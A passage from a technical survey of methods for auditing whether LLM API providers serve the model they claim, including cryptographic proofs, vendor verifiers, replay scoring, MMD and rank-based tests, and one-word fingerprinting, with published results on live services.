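|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 6 ms to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |
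| Baser and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 99 ms | 880 bytes plus the audited values | 12 ms |
| Song, faster mode | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MB | 10 ms for one type of proof |

These figures describe quite different guarantees. The 6 milliseconds cover a commitment to 64 tokens, and the check follows a single path. Song's 450 seconds produce a much stronger proof that is meant to hide the weights, but for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The faster proof system still lacks a complete argument that it hides everything it should. Song's test on Qwen3-30B-A3B took only 1.5 seconds, but it proved a narrower statement and exposed the weights it checked.

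Baser and colleagues calculate a provider overhead of 0.97% by comparing the 99 milliseconds it takes to commit to an answer with the 10 seconds it takes to generate one. The answer is 512 tokens long, generated at about 50 tokens per second, the speed of a GPU serving one customer. If the GPU generated 50 such answers in the same 10 seconds, committing to them would take about 5 seconds of computing. Most of this work seems to run outside the GPU, so it wouldn't necessarily halve the server's speed, but the overhead would no longer be 1%.

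A provider could limit the work by proving only the few answers an auditor selects. Song's system allows this because the proof comes after the answer, but the provider still has to store the record of every answer until the auditor has made the selection. The tests in all four papers used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. The company that owns a closed model would have to install the recording software, publish the commitment and agree to the audits.

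## What can a customer find out without the provider's help?

Fingerprints and proofs require the provider to change its software. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses for model services and found that customers acting alone cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A customer can still send requests and study the answers, and two episodes in 2025 gave customers good reason to do so.

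### Faults in live services

Many companies host Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that users choose a host for speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy. Moonshot therefore released a tool that sends every host the same conversations. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool compares each host with Moonshot's own service on when the model decides to call a piece of software and what those calls contain.

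In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, Moonshot's main service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service made 1,984 and the host Fireworks made 1,703. Every call was valid. Moonshot's two services differ by only 26 calls, so Fireworks's shortfall of 255 is probably not chance, but the counts don't show what caused it. Some possible causes are mundane, such as an outdated chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM, and its main advice is to use copies of the model with an updated template.

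Moonshot has since expanded the tool into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it now also tests image input, agentic coding and long answers to AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which are meant to expose KV cache bugs and damage from quantization. Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the causes of faults, lets hosts test new models before release, and plans a public leaderboard. Benchmark scores are a coarse measure, though. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, honest bf16 runs of one small reasoning model varied by about 9 points on a similar set of problems, so a host's score would have to be far lower, or repeatedly lower, to be strong evidence of a fault.

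The other episode involved a closed model. Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude. InfoQ (2025) summarises the three bugs:

- A routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31.
- A server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in late August, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
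- A compiler bug disrupted token selection in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug affected a fast approximate method for finding the highest-scoring tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until August 26, when Anthropic removed the workaround. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so a customer who repeated a bad request might have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method. It also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025), but customers could not check this claim by replaying requests.

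### Replay at temperature zero

A customer can replay an open-weight model's answers without a seed or a fingerprint by requesting them at temperature 0. The Token-DiFR score then has no noise and equals the trusted model's highest logit minus its logit for the returned token.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method in November 2025 to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran four versions of the model on their own machines: one in bf16, one with FP8 weights, one with an FP8 KV cache and one with 4-bit weights. Each version answered the same 2,000 prompts in up to 500 tokens, and they used its average score against the bf16 model as a baseline for comparison. They then sent the prompts to the five services and scored about 500,000 tokens from each.

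| Provider | Average score | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the bf16 and FP8-cache yardsticks | Consistent with its advertised near-bf16 setup |
| Silicon Flow | Near the FP8-weights yardstick | Consistent with its advertised FP8 setup |
| Cerebras | Higher | Older chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Higher | Older chat template and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | Higher | None given |

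With half a million tokens per provider, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But a high score does not show that a provider served a worse model. Karvonen and colleagues inspected the output from Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that both used an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt. Their models therefore received a slightly different prompt from the one used in the replay, which probably explains much of the gap.

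Karvonen and colleagues did not try to separate the template's effect from other causes. A customer could do so by replaying the answers with the older template. If the score fell to the bf16 level, the template would explain the result. If it stayed high, quantization or another change would become more likely.

Such an audit costs a dollar or two for half a million tokens, at a few dollars per million. It is also less vulnerable to the temperature trick that defeats cross-entropy, because greedy decoding largely fixes the answer. A provider could generate several candidates and return the one to which the claimed model assigns the highest probability, but that would add cost and delay. The main weakness is still that the provider can recognise such requests.

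### Comparing two sets of answers

Most customers use higher temperatures, at which an honest provider and a trusted copy of the model produce different texts. A customer can then collect many answers from each and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) bases such a test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions.

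The test needs a measure of similarity, k, between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the answers have the same token or character. If a and a′ are answers from the trusted model and b and b′ are answers from the provider, the distance is

MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also agree at 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they agree at only 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted model and records how often the distance between them is at least 6.

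In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They allowed a false positive rate of 5%. Against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, the test's median power (the probability of flagging a model that differs) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, but that matters little to customers who were promised 16 bits. When a model had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

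Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published Llama weights. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the weights, repeated each test on ten samples, and counted a service as different only if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Each test cost at most $0.93.

Perplexity's services failed every test. On one task, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was from Llama 3 8B. This does not mean that Perplexity had swapped the model, because a lower sampling temperature could also explain why its answers varied less than the reference's.

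### Ranking each answer

The MMD test needs several answers to the same prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* avoids this by requesting only one answer per prompt and generating 100 reference answers with a trusted copy of the model.

The test scores each answer using the trusted model's ranking of its tokens. A token's rank is 1 if the model gave it the highest probability, 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The customer then compares the provider's answer with the 100 reference answers. If 30 of them score lower and none tie, the provider's answer has a position of 0.30.

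If the provider runs the claimed model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so over 100 prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that chooses less likely tokens will push the positions towards 1. The customer uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the spread is too uneven.

The next table shows the test's power to detect quantization with 100 prompts and answers of up to 30 tokens, averaged over providers that use the quantized model for anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests. The false positive rate was set at 5%, so an average near 5% means the test did no better than chance.

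| Claimed model | 4-bit copy: rank test | 4-bit copy: MMD | 8-bit copy: rank test | 8-bit copy: MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |

Neither test is good at detecting 8-bit copies, whose output is almost as typical of the claimed model as the model's own. Both are far better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to remove safety restrictions, for which the rank test's average power was 86–90%.

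On live services, the rank test rejected Llama 3.2 3B from Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of trials. The MMD test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

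Ordinary hardware differences can raise the rate of false rejections. In a control run with the same models on an A100 instead of the reference A6000, the rank test rejected them in 6–9% of trials and MMD in 8–14%, although both tests were set to a 5% false-rejection rate.

### Allowing for honest settings

Hardware causes much less variation than the settings providers choose. A provider may apply its own temperature, add a default system prompt or use a penalty that discourages repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to accept all these variations while still detecting a provider that sends a few requests to another model.

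It relies on the fact that a setting usually shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute produces some answers that are very unusual for the claimed model. The test measures how unusual an answer is by the surprisal of its tokens, −ln p(t), compared with the surprisal the model itself expects at that position. In the earlier example with "river", "lake" and "sea", the expected surprisal is 0.79. "River" has 0.43 and "sea" has 2.93. In an honest answer, the tokens above and below expectation roughly cancel. The score for a whole answer is

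z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of the surprisal).

The customer sends 200 different prompts and replays the answers through the claimed model. The test then works in three steps:

1. It finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to about zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.
2. It counts the answers that still have z above 3.
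3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold, which comes from local runs of the claimed model with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The threshold is the lowest count that keeps the false positive rate within 5% for every one of these configurations. It ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

The table shows the statistical power to detect a provider that substitutes another model on 10% of requests. Short answers have up to 30 tokens, and long answers have up to 400 and were generated with the provider's default settings.

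| Claimed model | Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
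| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, is the hardest substitute to detect. It's also the least profitable, because a model of the same size saves little computing. A host serving it is more likely to have been slow to upgrade than to be committing fraud. Detection also depends on how the substitute is served. With long answers, the test usually detects Qwen3.6-27B when an outside provider serves it, but at most 7% of the time when the developer's platform does, even if its answers make up a quarter of the total.

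At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, which is enough to exceed the threshold if most of them look unusual. At 1%, only about two come from the substitute, so an audit of this size would almost never detect the substitution.

The substitution figures come from simulated mixtures, in which real answers from the substitutes replaced some of the claimed model's locally generated answers. The false positive rates come from 26 live services that appeared honest. The highest rate was 6.9%, and all but three services had rates below 1%. TokenRhythm classified the services as honest from their documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so a service that cheated discreetly could be among them.

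The result depends heavily on which configurations the list counts as legitimate. If the list had left out repetition and presence penalties, the test would have flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers. A service that openly adds its own system prompt still failed in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list includes 8-bit weights and, for Qwen, some 4-bit ones, so the test is not meant to detect quantization. It flagged services with FP4 weights in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers.

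TokenRhythm also calibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests on the same configurations. Neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 short answers. A version of the MMD test closer to the original, with ten answers per prompt, also failed, even at a substitution rate of 25%. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which mostly concern larger changes judged against one or two reference setups. But a customer who wants to avoid accusing honest hosts with unusual settings has to give up much of those tests' power.

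### Closed models

A customer of a closed model cannot run a trusted copy, but can sometimes use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the MMD test to compare unofficial resellers with the developer's service. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

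*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a test that needs even less text. It prompts a model in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a color or a city. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each overuses different answers. The test compares how often each answer appears with how often a trusted service returns it.

Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44, or about 21 cents each. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones when the threshold is set to make these rates equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates are just under 11%.

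These error rates are too high to justify accusing a provider after one audit. The rates may be even higher for a customer comparing hosts, because the comparisons without a substitution split one model's answers in half instead of using a second provider. When Bruckner compared different providers of the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed as much as unrelated models do. Some of these providers may have served another model, but quantization, hidden prompts or different sampling settings could also cause such differences. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning the customer cannot switch off.

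### What a customer gives up

| Method | Needs the weights | Answers requested in published tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay at temperature 0 | Yes | 2,000 of up to 500 tokens | The provider can recognise the setting |
| MMD test | No, only reference answers | 250 of up to 50 tokens | Formatting and settings can look like substitution |
| Rank test | Yes | 100 of up to 30 tokens | Misses most 8-bit copies |
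| *API-TAIL* | Yes | 200 of up to 30 or 400 tokens | Accepts quantization and can miss older releases |
| One-word answers | No, only reference answers | About 120 to 1,200 of one word | Error rates of 7–11% |

Replay at temperature 0 keeps most of the precision of a seeded replay, because the customer knows which token to expect at each position. The other methods only test whether the text is typical of the claimed model. With a known seed, Token-DiFR detected an FP8 cache in Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 to 5,000 tokens at a false positive rate below 1%. The rank test could hardly detect 8-bit weights, even with up to 3,000 tokens and a false positive rate of 5%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

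The rank test also requires more computation from the customer than a replay would. To judge 100 answers of 30 tokens, the customer generates 10,000 reference answers, or up to 300,000 tokens. A replay would need one prefill pass over each of the 100 answers.

In return, the customer can test ordinary requests at any temperature, even if the provider does not accept a seed. These methods can also track a service over time. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can be the service's own earlier answers, which requires neither the weights nor a trusted provider. A customer who had saved Claude's answers from July 2025 could have tested whether those from late August differed, although detecting a fault that affected only some requests would have required a large sample.
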